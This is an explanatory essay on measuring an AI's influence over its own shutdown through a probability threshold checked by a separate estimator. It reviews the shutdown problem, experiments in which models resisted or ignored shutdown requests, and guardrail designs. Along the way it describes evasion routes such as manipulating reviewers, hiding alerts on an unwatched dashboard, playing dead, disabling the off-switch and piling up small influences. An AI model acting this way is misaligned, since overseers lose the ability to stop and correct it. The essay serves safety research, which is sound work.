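# Measuring an AI's influence over its own shutdown from outside the AI

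## What is an AI's influence over its own shutdown, and why let someone else measure it?

The shutdown influence of an AI system is the change that one of its actions makes to the probability that people will switch it off. An AI has a large influence if it disables its own off-switch, talks its operators out of using the switch, or hides the warnings that would have prompted them to use it. One way to keep an AI from interfering with its own shutdown is to forbid any action whose influence exceeds a set amount. This rule requires someone to put a number on the influence of every action. The acting agent, meaning the AI that does things in the world and that people may want to stop, is the obvious candidate but not an especially trustworthy one. A separate model could supply the number instead, or the overseers could, meaning the people with the authority to shut the agent down.

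### The shutdown problem

The difficulty behind the rule has been called the shutdown problem since Nate Soares and colleagues described it in 2015. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes it as the task of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

An AI that knows it can be switched off, and can affect whether that happens, has a reason to prevent it, because almost any goal goes better for an agent that is still running. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're ..." The agent doesn't have to fear death or value itself, since staying on helps it fetch the coffee. MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, doesn't pose this problem because it doesn't know that people could switch it off and has no means of stopping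 them.

Thornley states the worry precisely as a decision problem. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. The options are otherwise identical. Thornley proves that an agent satisfying six mild-looking conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and reliably try to cause it if it prefers to stop. One condition is just that the agent prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it likes better, which seems hard for a sensible agent to do without.

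The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but useful agents will seldom be like that. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts and that prefers more facts to fewer, whether its run is short or long. If six possible short runs (zero to five facts) are each compared with six possible long ones, then under standard assumptions about preference, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairings. In the other 30 or more, it may have a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. A patient agent will also give up facts to do so. For example, if it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown in between.

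One could try to train an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result, because a capable agent could tamper in many ways and no simple formula covers them all. It could hide conduct that people would object to, argue misleadingly, make threats, recruit other agents or build a decoy button. A limit on influence is attractive here because it restricts the AI's effect on the probability of shutdown, whatever the method. It would cover both a decoy button and a misleading argument, provided that whoever does the measuring notices the effect.

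### Do agents in fact resist?

Some arguments for existential risk rely on the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would accept shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this claim needs much more defence before it can support those arguments. Even if staying on serves some goal the agent has, it may not serve all its goals taken together, since these may include respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would hinder many goals.

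Thorstad also thinks that Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of a dog that drops something it wants to eat when told to. A request is also evidence. If people urgently ask an agent to shut down, the agent should think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues (2016) formalize this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, the agent's incentive to leave the switch working has two parts, a loss and a gain. If the switch went off at random, the agent would see only the loss. The gain grows with the agent's uncertainty about the value of its plan and with how closely the person's decision follows that value, and it is zero for an agent that is already certain.

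These are good objections to the step from "agents may resist shutdown" to "agents may resist shutdown in a catastrophe", but they weaken the case for measuring influence less. A limit on influence is worth having if agents sometimes shift the odds of their own shutdown, whatever the stakes or the reason, and much of that shifting would happen before anyone has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's complaint that remedies for the shutdown problem can greatly reduce performance still applies to a limit that blocks useful actions.

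Thorstad reports the design and figures of the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command, and told them partway through that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad replies that no serious harm was at stake, that this is a single task, and that the persistent resistance comes largely from one model. Thorstad adds that a team at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining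 how to carry out the shutdown.

A newer study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), covers many tasks where Schlatter and colleagues used one, and finds lower rates of noncompliance. It took recordings of 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks and of 50 sessions of developers working with an AI, and inserted a request to stop partway through each. The study tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions per recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a signature to find out whether the request came from the trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B did worst, at 11.7% on the second benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% everywhere.

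Some of this looks like reasonable doubt about who was asking. In separate runs with no signature to check, Qwen's rate on that benchmark was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23.0%. But doubt cannot explain all of it, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had verified the request. Some of the models gave unfinished work as their reason, as in the coffee argument.

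Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model stops once the request arrives. They acknowledge the most important gap for a limit on influence, which is that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would have scored as fully compliant. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive based on two studies, and notes that neither tested long-horizon preventive action. Schlatter and colleagues did catch models changing whether an announced shutdown took place. However, these experiments provide little evidence about models' influence over the overseers' decision to order a shutdown.

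### The definition

Let S be the event that the overseers shut the agent down within some stated period, for instance at the next review. Let a be the action the agent proposes, and let b be the baseline, the conduct that serves as the comparison, which is usually doing nothing. Then

shutdown influence of a = P(S | a) − P(S | b)

and the rule allows a only if

|P(S | a) − P(S | b)| ≤ ε

where ε is the threshold. In Thornley's decision problem, with "leave the button alone" as the baseline, prevention has influence f − g, which is negative, and causing the pressing has influence h − g, which is positive.

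The probabilities must be interpreted causally. Suppose an AI makes extra backups whenever a shutdown looks likely. Backups and shutdowns will then be correlated in the records, but the backups don't cause the shutdowns, so their influence is zero.

Each of the other ingredients involves a choice. For S, the choice is what counts as a shutdown. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave, and lets the modeller add conditions, such as that the agent created no remote subagents before it stopped. The paper also describes "playing dead", where an agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can escape. If a careless definition of S counted that state as a shutdown, an agent could leave the probability of S unchanged while S no longer showed that it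 had really shut down.

Doing nothing is often not a neutral baseline. A company that employs an AI to run its servers will probably switch it off if it stops running them, so against that baseline almost any useful work counts as a large negative influence on the chance of shutdown. Applying the threshold to each action separately can also miss a large combined effect. Twelve actions that each lower the chance of shutdown by 0.008 all pass a threshold of 0.01, but together they lower it from 0.10 to 0.004.

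The rule limits the absolute size of the difference because an AI can make its own shutdown more likely as well as less likely. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI shutdown as its primary goal, with useful work as the fallback. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button just outside the inner one. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any AI with worrying capabilities can break out and shut itself down. An AI too weak to reach the button does the useful work instead. Conitzer suggests, for example, a public web page that shuts the AI down on a single visit, so that an AI that gained free access to the web would use the page to shut itself down.

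Conitzer offers this as a failsafe on top of other methods, and lists many ways it could go wrong. The AI might make major changes to the world to ensure its shutdown plan succeeds. It might find some terrible way to shut itself down, such as blowing up the world. People might respond to a shutdown by making the button harder to reach and carrying on. An agent with this goal has as much reason to raise the probability of shutdown as the coffee-fetcher has to lower it, for example by frightening its overseers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) accordingly includes in its problem statement that an agent should neither block nor force the activation of the shutdown mechanism.

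Whether the limit should treat increases and decreases alike is open to dispute. A two-sided limit would stop Conitzer's AI from pressing its own button, which is the sole purpose of that design. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests altogether, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage them. A designer who agreed could set a looser threshold for increases than for decreases.

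The forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives one reason to limit an agent's influence over its shutdown rather than build an agent that is indifferent to shutdown. It starts from two conditions that look sensible. The first is that if two actions leave the chance of shutdown equal, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. The second is that if one action is better supposing shutdown happens and also better supposing it doesn't, the agent should prefer that action, which means it won't accept a worse result in both cases to change the odds of shutdown. The post then constructs four options among which any agent that meets both conditions must have circular preferences. A limit on influence drops the second condition. It rules out the options with too much influence and lets the agent rank the rest by expected utility,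 so the agent may still use resources to shift the odds of its shutdown, but only up to the limit.

Another approach removes the AI's motive to influence its shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe "causal indifference", in which the agent plans for a weighted mixture of worlds with and without a shutdown instruction and ignores its own effect on which one occurs. It then has no incentive to control the instruction. However, it could still silence a noisy alarm for unrelated reasons and unintentionally remove the warning that would have led to a shutdown. A limit on measured influence covers such side effects as well as deliberate interference.

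### Good work and manipulation

An AI that does its job well is less likely to be shut down, and nobody wants to forbid that kind of influence. One commenter on the *Impossibility Proof* post observes that even an agent that accepts shutdown whenever its users want to shut it down has an interest in what they want. It can serve that interest by being helpful and helping users judge its helpfulness accurately, or by leaving them mistaken or deceiving them. Roughly, influence is legitimate if it works through the overseers' accurate picture of what the agent has done, and illegitimate if it distorts that picture or goes around it.

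Another commenter imagines an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies in cooperation with people, or it could release a virus that boosts intelligence and also rewrites human values so that nobody ever wants to shut the AI down. If the chance of shutdown is close to zero either way, the formula gives both plans practically the same shutdown influence when they are measured against any common baseline.

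The rule will sometimes forbid good actions and allow bad ones. With a threshold of 0.01, it forbids the agent from fixing a fault that has annoyed the overseers for months if the fix cuts the chance of shutdown from 0.10 to 0.05, but it allows a small false log entry that cuts the chance by 0.005. The two-sided rule, which also limits increases, forbids the agent from honestly reporting its own serious error when the report might raise the chance to 0.40, which seems plainly bad. A designer could choose a baseline that already includes ordinary competent work, so that only departures from it count, or could exempt truthful reports to the overseers. Both repairs are reasonable, but they bring back some of the judgement about what counts as manipulation that the number was supposed to make unnecessary.

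### Whose probabilities?

The formula uses a probability, P, and people can disagree about probabilities. In Thornley's theorems, f, g and h are the agent's own beliefs, which is right for predicting what the agent will do. But a rule meant to restrain the agent can use someone else's probabilities. The estimator, which supplies the probabilities, could be the agent itself, a separate guardrail model that blocks any action over the threshold, or the overseers, who would forecast their own decision.

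*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets out a design with five objectives in order of priority. One is to preserve people's access to the off-switch, and the paper suggests counterfactual causal influence as a way to measure this objective. Its proofs reduce the remaining safety problem to estimating the five quantities accurately, so the safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

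The main reason to have someone else estimate the agent's influence is that the agent benefits from understating it. If a plan would help the agent reach its goal and has an influence of 0.03, the agent can get the plan approved by reporting 0.009. Even without deliberate deceit, training that rewards finished tasks and gives no reward for blocked actions will tend to favour low estimates.

Some evidence suggests that models judge their own actions leniently even without such an incentive. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of the same actions in a fresh conversation and as something the model had just done. In a fresh conversation, the models' ratings of code patches separated working patches from failing ones with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.89 when a model rated a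 patch in the same turn in which it had written it. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the code when the patch was their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own.

Khullar and colleagues did not study estimates of shutdown, and the bias they found is probably not strategic. It appeared mainly when the action was in the model's own part of the conversation; telling a model that it had written something made little difference. This suggests that a second copy of the same model, shown the proposal in a fresh conversation, would avoid much of the bias. Using a copy would be a weaker defence against deliberately skewed estimates, because the copy may share the original's aims.

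Using an estimator separate from the agent also lets the overseers audit the estimates. They can record each estimate before the agent acts and later compare it with what they did. They can also freeze the estimator, run it on past decisions, and check whether its estimates change sensibly when they vary the details of a proposal. If they relied on the agent's own probabilities, they could judge them only from its reports and behaviour. The audit will be slow if shutdowns are rare, because at a 0.10 chance of shutdown per review, ten reviews yield about one shutdown to learn from.

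One large drawback of measuring from outside is that the agent may know the most. It does the work, reads the logs and sees how people react to them. Suppose an AI runs a company's servers, and the chance that the overseers will shut it down at the next review is 0.10. It proposes to move its alerts, the messages that tell staff when something has gone wrong, to a new dashboard. The estimator's best guess is that the move would lower the chance of shutdown to 0.098, an influence of −0.002. The threshold is 0.01, so the action passes.

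Unlike the estimator, the agent knows that the strictest reviewer never opens the new dashboard, so moving the alerts there lowers the chance of shutdown to 0.02. On the agent's figures, the influence is −0.08, eight times what the threshold allows, and the action would fail. But the rule uses the estimator's figure, so the action passes and the alerts move. This can happen without anyone lying. The new dashboard may well be better, the estimator may have reasoned well from the information it had, and perhaps nobody thought to ask the agent which reviewers look at which dashboards.

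## How would a separate guardrail model calculate the influence?

The idea of checking an AI's actions with a separate model draws heavily on the guaranteed safe AI framework, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The framework has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model's predictions to check the output against the specification, and issues a guarantee that outsiders can audit. The AI can remain a black box because the guarantee concerns only what it does.

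### The framework applied to shutdown

Dalrymple and colleagues mostly discuss specifications about harm, so applying their framework to shutdown is an inference. For example, the specification could be "do not alter the overseers' shutdown decision", and the agent could be an AI that runs a company's servers.

The world model would have to cover every route from the agent's outputs to the off-switch, including which alerts reach which dashboards, who opens them, how reviewers weigh what they read, and whether the switch works. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include all future effects relevant to the specification. That would be difficult here because overseers may react to almost anything an agent does.

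Nearly every action shifts the chance of shutdown a little, so the specification can't be taken literally. It would have to limit the size of the shift, as the threshold ε does. The framework allows this because a specification may refer to counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one that captures everything people might want). A plain-English instruction interpreted by a black-box AI is at level 2, and a formula with a handwritten definition of shutdown would be at about level 3.

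The verifier could give several kinds of guarantee. It might prove that every alert reaches every reviewer, or that an action lowers the chance of shutdown by at most 0.01. If it can't prove either, it might produce an estimate that provably approaches a correct bound as the computation runs longer, although nobody could be sure how close the estimate was at any given time.

The overseers are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing the ways each person might behave, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. If the list includes the possibility that the strictest reviewer never opens the new dashboard, the verifier finds a case in which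 moving the alerts cuts the chance of shutdown from 0.10 to 0.02, and it rejects the move. But somebody has to think of that possibility first, and if the list included every odd reaction a reviewer might have, the verifier would reject almost everything.

### A criticism, a reply and the state of the programme

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about the real world are out of reach because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, nobody could collect good enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one biological proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

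*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's authors, accepts that a guarantee applies only to a model, but argues that the model can be right without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without specifying the temperature. The model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge.

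This is a good answer for temperatures. Overseers are harder, because the model would have to cover human psychology, and a commenter on the reply asked how anyone would produce a model of that which is cautious in the same way. The framework looks more promising for the mechanical part of shutdown. An engineer could try to prove that the agent stops within a second of somebody pressing the switch, regardless of what the reviewers are like or why they pressed it. That proof wouldn't need a model of human psychology, but it also wouldn't protect against an agent that talks the reviewers out of pressing the switch.

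Long deployments also weaken the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001 at each step, a proof that covers 100 steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least 0.90, but for 1,000 steps that lower bound falls to 0.37. The solution proposed in the reply is to verify short stretches, and to shut down or switch to a safe mode if the next stretch fails verification. This needs some care with shutdown influence, because an agent's actions this week can affect a review next month.

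The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work in this area through a programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency dropped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this. General models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA later also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems.

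Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write and check proofs, and it ends in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it has £59 million in funding, including £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. As an example of a specification, Ammann gives an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which has nearly the same form as a limit on shutdown influence. But her long list of possible applications, from compilers to vaccine supply chains, includes nothing like a group of people deciding whether to switch off an AI.

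### The guardrail formula

A learned model could replace a handmade one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a model that takes a question in ordinary language and some context, and returns a probability. They want to train it to approximate the posterior, which is the set of probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same data. Ordinary computer code, which they call the scaffold, decides what to do with the answers and can use the model as a guardrail.

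Bengio and colleagues work out the guardrail for the case where the thing to be checked is one of the predictor's own answers, since even an answer can do damage once people act on it. The designers begin by choosing a harmful event, H, and describing it in words. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it withholds it. It then calculates

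increase in risk = logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))

and withholds the answer if the increase is at least α, a threshold that the designers set. Here Q stands for the predictor's probability, and c is the context, such as the question and perhaps a history of earlier ones. The scaffold treats every other question in the same way in both cases, so the difference reflects this one answer. Bengio and colleagues advise setting α low enough to leave room for errors in the predictor's estimates.

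The logit, or log-odds, is another way of writing a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2, while 0.90 has log-odds of about +2.2.

The "do" marks an intervention. The chance of a shutdown *given that* the agent made extra backups can differ from the chance if somebody *made* the agent create them. Suppose something goes wrong in 20% of weeks, and the agent makes extra backups in those weeks and no others. The overseers never look at the backups. They shut the agent down in 40% of the bad weeks and 2.5% of the good ones, or 10% of weeks overall. In the records, the chance of shutdown is therefore 0.40 in weeks with extra backups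 and 0.025 in weeks without them, so the backups appear to affect shutdown. But if somebody decided by coin toss whether the agent made extra backups, the chance would be 0.10 either way, so their influence is zero.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require the predictor to answer questions about interventions correctly. An intervention may change only the predictor's predictions about the future. Otherwise, when asked to suppose that the agent makes backups, the predictor might treat the backups as evidence that something had already gone wrong.

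This way of asking loses information when the agent knows more than the estimator. If an agent with inside knowledge proposes to move the alerts, the proposal itself is evidence that moving them might matter, but an intervention ignores that evidence. The designers could keep it by recording in the context c that the agent made the proposal, so that it counts in both of the cases the predictor compares.

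The forecasts can also change the outcome if the overseers see them. Overseers who read that there is a 0.40 chance they will shut the agent down may look harder at its work, raising the chance to 0.60. Bengio and colleagues handle this by looking for a forecast that would still be right after people read it. There may be several such forecasts or none, and Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose by explicit rules that people can audit. For shutdown, it would be simpler to keep the forecasts sealed until the review is over.

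### Replacing harm with shutdown

In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, H is the event that the AI system has taken actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down, such as copying itself to an outside server or persuading operators to disable monitoring. This is close to shutdown influence, but they don't apply the formula to the chance of shutdown itself, so doing that would extend their proposal.

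Substituting new terms into the formula isn't enough to measure influence over shutdown, because the formula counts only increases in probability. Suppose we replaced H with S, the event that the overseers shut the agent down, releasing an answer with the agent's proposed action a, and withholding the answer with the baseline b. The formula would then block an action that made shutdown more likely, such as an honest report of a mistake, and let the agent disable its own off-switch.

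To catch influence in both directions, the scaffold has to run the formula twice, once for S and once for the event that the overseers *don't* shut the agent down:

upward influence = logit Q(S | c, do(a)) − logit Q(S | c, do(b))

downward influence = logit Q(not S | c, do(a)) − logit Q(not S | c, do(b))

The guardrail blocks the action if either figure reaches its threshold. For a perfectly consistent estimator, the two figures are the same size with opposite signs, so the extra questions would add no information. But Bengio and colleagues don't expect a real predictor to be perfectly consistent. Asking both ways is also an easy way to test the estimator, since its probabilities for S and not S should add up to 1. And with two separate figures, designers can easily give increases a looser threshold than decreases.

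Alternatively, H could be the event that the agent *interfered with* the shutdown decision, as in the example about oversight. Only increases matter for this event, so the original formula works unchanged. This definition also avoids penalising good work, since fixing an annoying fault wouldn't count as interference.

Interference is much harder to check than shutdown. After a review, everyone knows whether the overseers shut the agent down, so they can score the estimator's forecasts. But a successful deception may leave records that look just like those of a month without deception. Somebody also has to decide what counts as interference. Bengio and colleagues suggest describing H in ordinary language and letting the predictor consider several interpretations of it, so that a worrying one raises the estimated risk. They admit that a definition of harm that could withstand heavy optimisation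 would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, and I see no reason to think interference is easier to define.

The chance of shutdown can also hide sabotage. Suppose the overseers are so pleased with an agent that the chance of their shutting it down is 0.001. If the agent destroys its off-switch, the chance falls to zero, a change of only 0.001, which passes a threshold of 0.01. Yet the overseers have lost all control. Designers can expose this by splitting the event in two:

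P(S) = P(the overseers order a shutdown) × P(the agent stops, if they order it)

Destroying the switch takes the last factor, the probability that the agent stops if ordered to, from nearly 1 to 0, however unlikely an order may be. Persuading the reviewers not to order a shutdown changes the other factor, the probability of an order. A guardrail that limits each factor separately would catch both actions, and engineers don't need to wait for a real emergency to test whether the agent stops when ordered.

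### What log-odds change

Section 1's rule limits the change in the probability of shutdown, while Bengio and colleagues limit the change in its log-odds. These limits differ greatly when shutdown is very unlikely or almost certain.

| Chance of shutdown | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.098 | −0.002 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 to 0.02 | −0.08 | −1.7 |
| 0.002 to 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.7 |
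| 0.999 to 0.99 | −0.009 | −2.3 |

The top two rows show the estimator's and the agent's figures for moving the alerts. At probabilities near 0.10, a limit of 0.01 in probability is roughly equivalent to a limit of 0.1 in log-odds. The estimator's figure is within either limit, while the agent's exceeds both.

The two measures disagree on the other rows. A limit of 0.01 in probability would allow a fall from 0.999 to 0.99, although that fall makes the agent ten times as likely to survive an almost certain shutdown. This may be when the overseers most need the shutdown to work, and the change is large in log-odds. But a limit of 0.1 in log-odds would also block a fall from 0.002 to 0.001, which might come from nothing more than a slightly tidier status report. To judge such cases, the estimator would have to be accurate to less than a thousandth, which an audit could hardly confirm when only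 one review in 500 ends in shutdown.

Bengio and colleagues replace any probability very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed cut-off, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. With cut-offs at 0.01 and 0.99, both bottom rows would show no change. This removes the false alarm about the status report, but it also hides the weakening of a nearly certain shutdown. A sensible compromise might be to limit the change in probability for the overseers' decision to order a shutdown, and the change in log-odds for whether the agent stops when they do.

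### When doing nothing is not the safe default

The formula compares taking an action with withholding it, and Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice. When withholding is itself risky, they say, the threshold needs separate analysis and an agent needs a cautious default action or policy.

The assumption often fails for shutdown, as with the AI that runs the servers. If the chance of shutdown is 0.90 when that AI stops working and 0.10 when it keeps working, then continuing to work has a downward influence of 4.4 in log-odds, and the guardrail would block the AI's whole job. The guardrail could also do harm in smaller ways, for example by letting an agent begin to move a database and then blocking the step that finishes the move.

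Withholding information can itself be manipulative. An honest report of a serious error that raises the chance of shutdown from 0.10 to 0.40 has an upward influence of 1.8, so a guardrail that uses silence as its baseline blocks the report. The overseers then don't learn about the error, and the guardrail has protected the agent from a shutdown they might have chosen.

The baseline of ordinary competent work avoids this if it is a routine that the overseers have approved in advance and that includes reporting errors promptly. Against this baseline, sending the report has no influence, while staying silent has a downward influence of 1.8. The guardrail blocks the silence, which in practice means that the scaffold sends the report itself. The overseers have to write the routine carefully because the limit doesn't apply to anything in it.

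### Small actions that add up

A limit on single actions doesn't stop small changes from adding up. Twenty actions that each lower the chance of shutdown by 0.004 would all pass a threshold of 0.01, but together they lower it from 0.10 to 0.02, the same drop that moving the alerts would cause in one step.

Measuring influence in log-odds helps a little, because the same fall of 0.004 in the chance counts for more as the chance gets smaller. The fall is 0.045 in log-odds for the first action and 0.19 for the last. A threshold of 0.1 would stop the sixteenth action, but the chance would already have fallen to 0.04. An agent that took twenty steps of 0.085 in log-odds would pass every check and still lower the chance to 0.02.

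Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold, A_safe, for a whole deployment. It applies to

total increase in risk = logit P(H | do(use the guardrail throughout)) − logit P(H | do(withhold everything))

A predictor counts as dangerous if this total exceeds A_safe, and the paper's main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce one. For the twenty actions, the total downward influence is 1.7, which would exceed a limit of 0.5. When the outcome is shutdown, the baseline must again be an approved routine instead of "withhold everything", because overseers would almost certainly switch off an AI that never did anything.

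Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the total can exceed A_safe even if every individual check passes, so someone must check or assume that it doesn't for each deployment. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing a total budget among the actions. With a budget of 0.5 and twenty actions, each action could use 0.025, and the guardrail would block the first fall of 0.004. But with 10,000 actions, each could use only 0.00005, far less than any estimator could plausibly measure.

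A running budget, which subtracts each action's influence from a total allowance, suits such an agent better because most of its actions would use almost none of the allowance. The budget should track upward and downward influence separately. If one could cancel the other, an agent could offset hiding a serious fault by making some harmless ones more visible.

The budget also depends on the estimator having a record of what has already happened. Suppose two channels carry the same alarm. Removing either one alone lowers the chance of shutdown from 0.10 to 0.099, but removing both lowers it to 0.02. If the context includes the first removal, the guardrail calculates an influence of 1.7 for the second and blocks it. But if two copies of the agent each propose a removal at the same time, and separate guardrails check them without sharing records, both removals pass. Bengio and colleagues leave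 open whether their safety properties hold when several predictors interact.

Even the threshold for a whole deployment is limited, because the P in its formula is the ideal posterior, not the true probability. If the data don't show that the strictest reviewer ignores the new dashboard, an ideal Bayesian reasoner would also estimate the influence of moving the alerts at about 0.02 in log-odds. A predictor that approved the move would then count as safe by this definition, although the agent's information gives the true figure, 1.7.

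## Can a cautious estimator bound the true influence when it is unsure how the world works?

An ideal Bayesian reasoner can approve moving the alerts because it averages over everything it considers possible. If it assigns a 0.05 chance to the strictest reviewer ignoring the new dashboard, its estimate includes only a twentieth of the influence the AI would have in that case. A more cautious estimator would calculate the influence under each credible theory separately and use the highest figure. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves when a figure of this kind is at least as high as the true risk. The paper is about harm in general, so applying its results to shutdown is an inference, though a small one.

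### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues start with a committee of wise people, each with a theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is true, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the harm from a proposed action, the other estimates may outweigh that of the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate instead, its figure can't be lower than the right member's.

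Real theories aren't equally plausible, and a committee with room for every conceivable theory would include one that makes any given action a disaster. So the estimator needs a rule for which theories to take seriously. It begins with a prior, the probability it gives each theory before seeing any data, and updates it:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A theory that made the data likely gains, and one that made them unlikely loses.

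### When the data are independent

In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, like rolls of the same die. Suppose the estimator has a list of theories, possibly infinite, that all make different predictions about the observations, and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. Then, by Proposition 3.1, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1 with probability 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it is the most probable theory.

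Proposition 3.3 turns this into a bound on harm. The estimator multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it assigns to the proposed action, and picks the theory with the largest product. Once the true theory is the most probable, the chosen theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one.

Let p\* be the posterior of the true theory and h\* the probability of harm under it, and let p and h be the same quantities for the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. The true theory has the highest posterior, so p\*h ≥ ph. The other theory has the largest product, so ph ≥ p\*h\*. Together these give p\*h ≥ p\*h\*, and dividing by p\* gives h ≥ h\*.

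We can't tell from the proposition when that point arrives. Each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's posterior probability and a rival's, on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two theories predict. For shutdowns this amount can be small. Suppose the alerts have moved and the true chance of shutdown at each review is 0.02, while a rival theory puts it at 0.098 and starts out 14 times as probable. Each review then adds about 0.05 to the logarithm on average, so the true theory needs about 53 reviews to become as probable as its rival, or more than four years of monthly reviews. These reviews can take place only after the alerts have moved, but the guardrail was supposed to determine beforehand whether to move them.

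The true theory also has to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an estimator that considers only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and one that it is equally biased towards tails. As the tosses continue, the estimator keeps switching forever between being almost certain of one theory and almost certain of the other.

### When the agent's behaviour shapes the data

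Observations of an acting agent aren't independent, because the overseers react to what the agent does and each review depends on the last one. A theory therefore assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and its next prediction can depend on everything observed so far. The posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1, because the agent may never take the actions that would show the other theories to be false.

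The true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior. By Proposition 4.2, for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the posterior never falls below δ times the prior is at least 1 − δ. For example, if the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.005.

Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory as a stock price. If the prior is 0.1, the price starts at 10. They prove that the price never rises on average when the true theory generates the data. For the posterior to fall to 0.005, the price would have to rise twentyfold, to 200. If the chance of that were more than one in twenty, someone could make a profit on average by buying at 10 and selling if it reached 200, which would contradict the proof.

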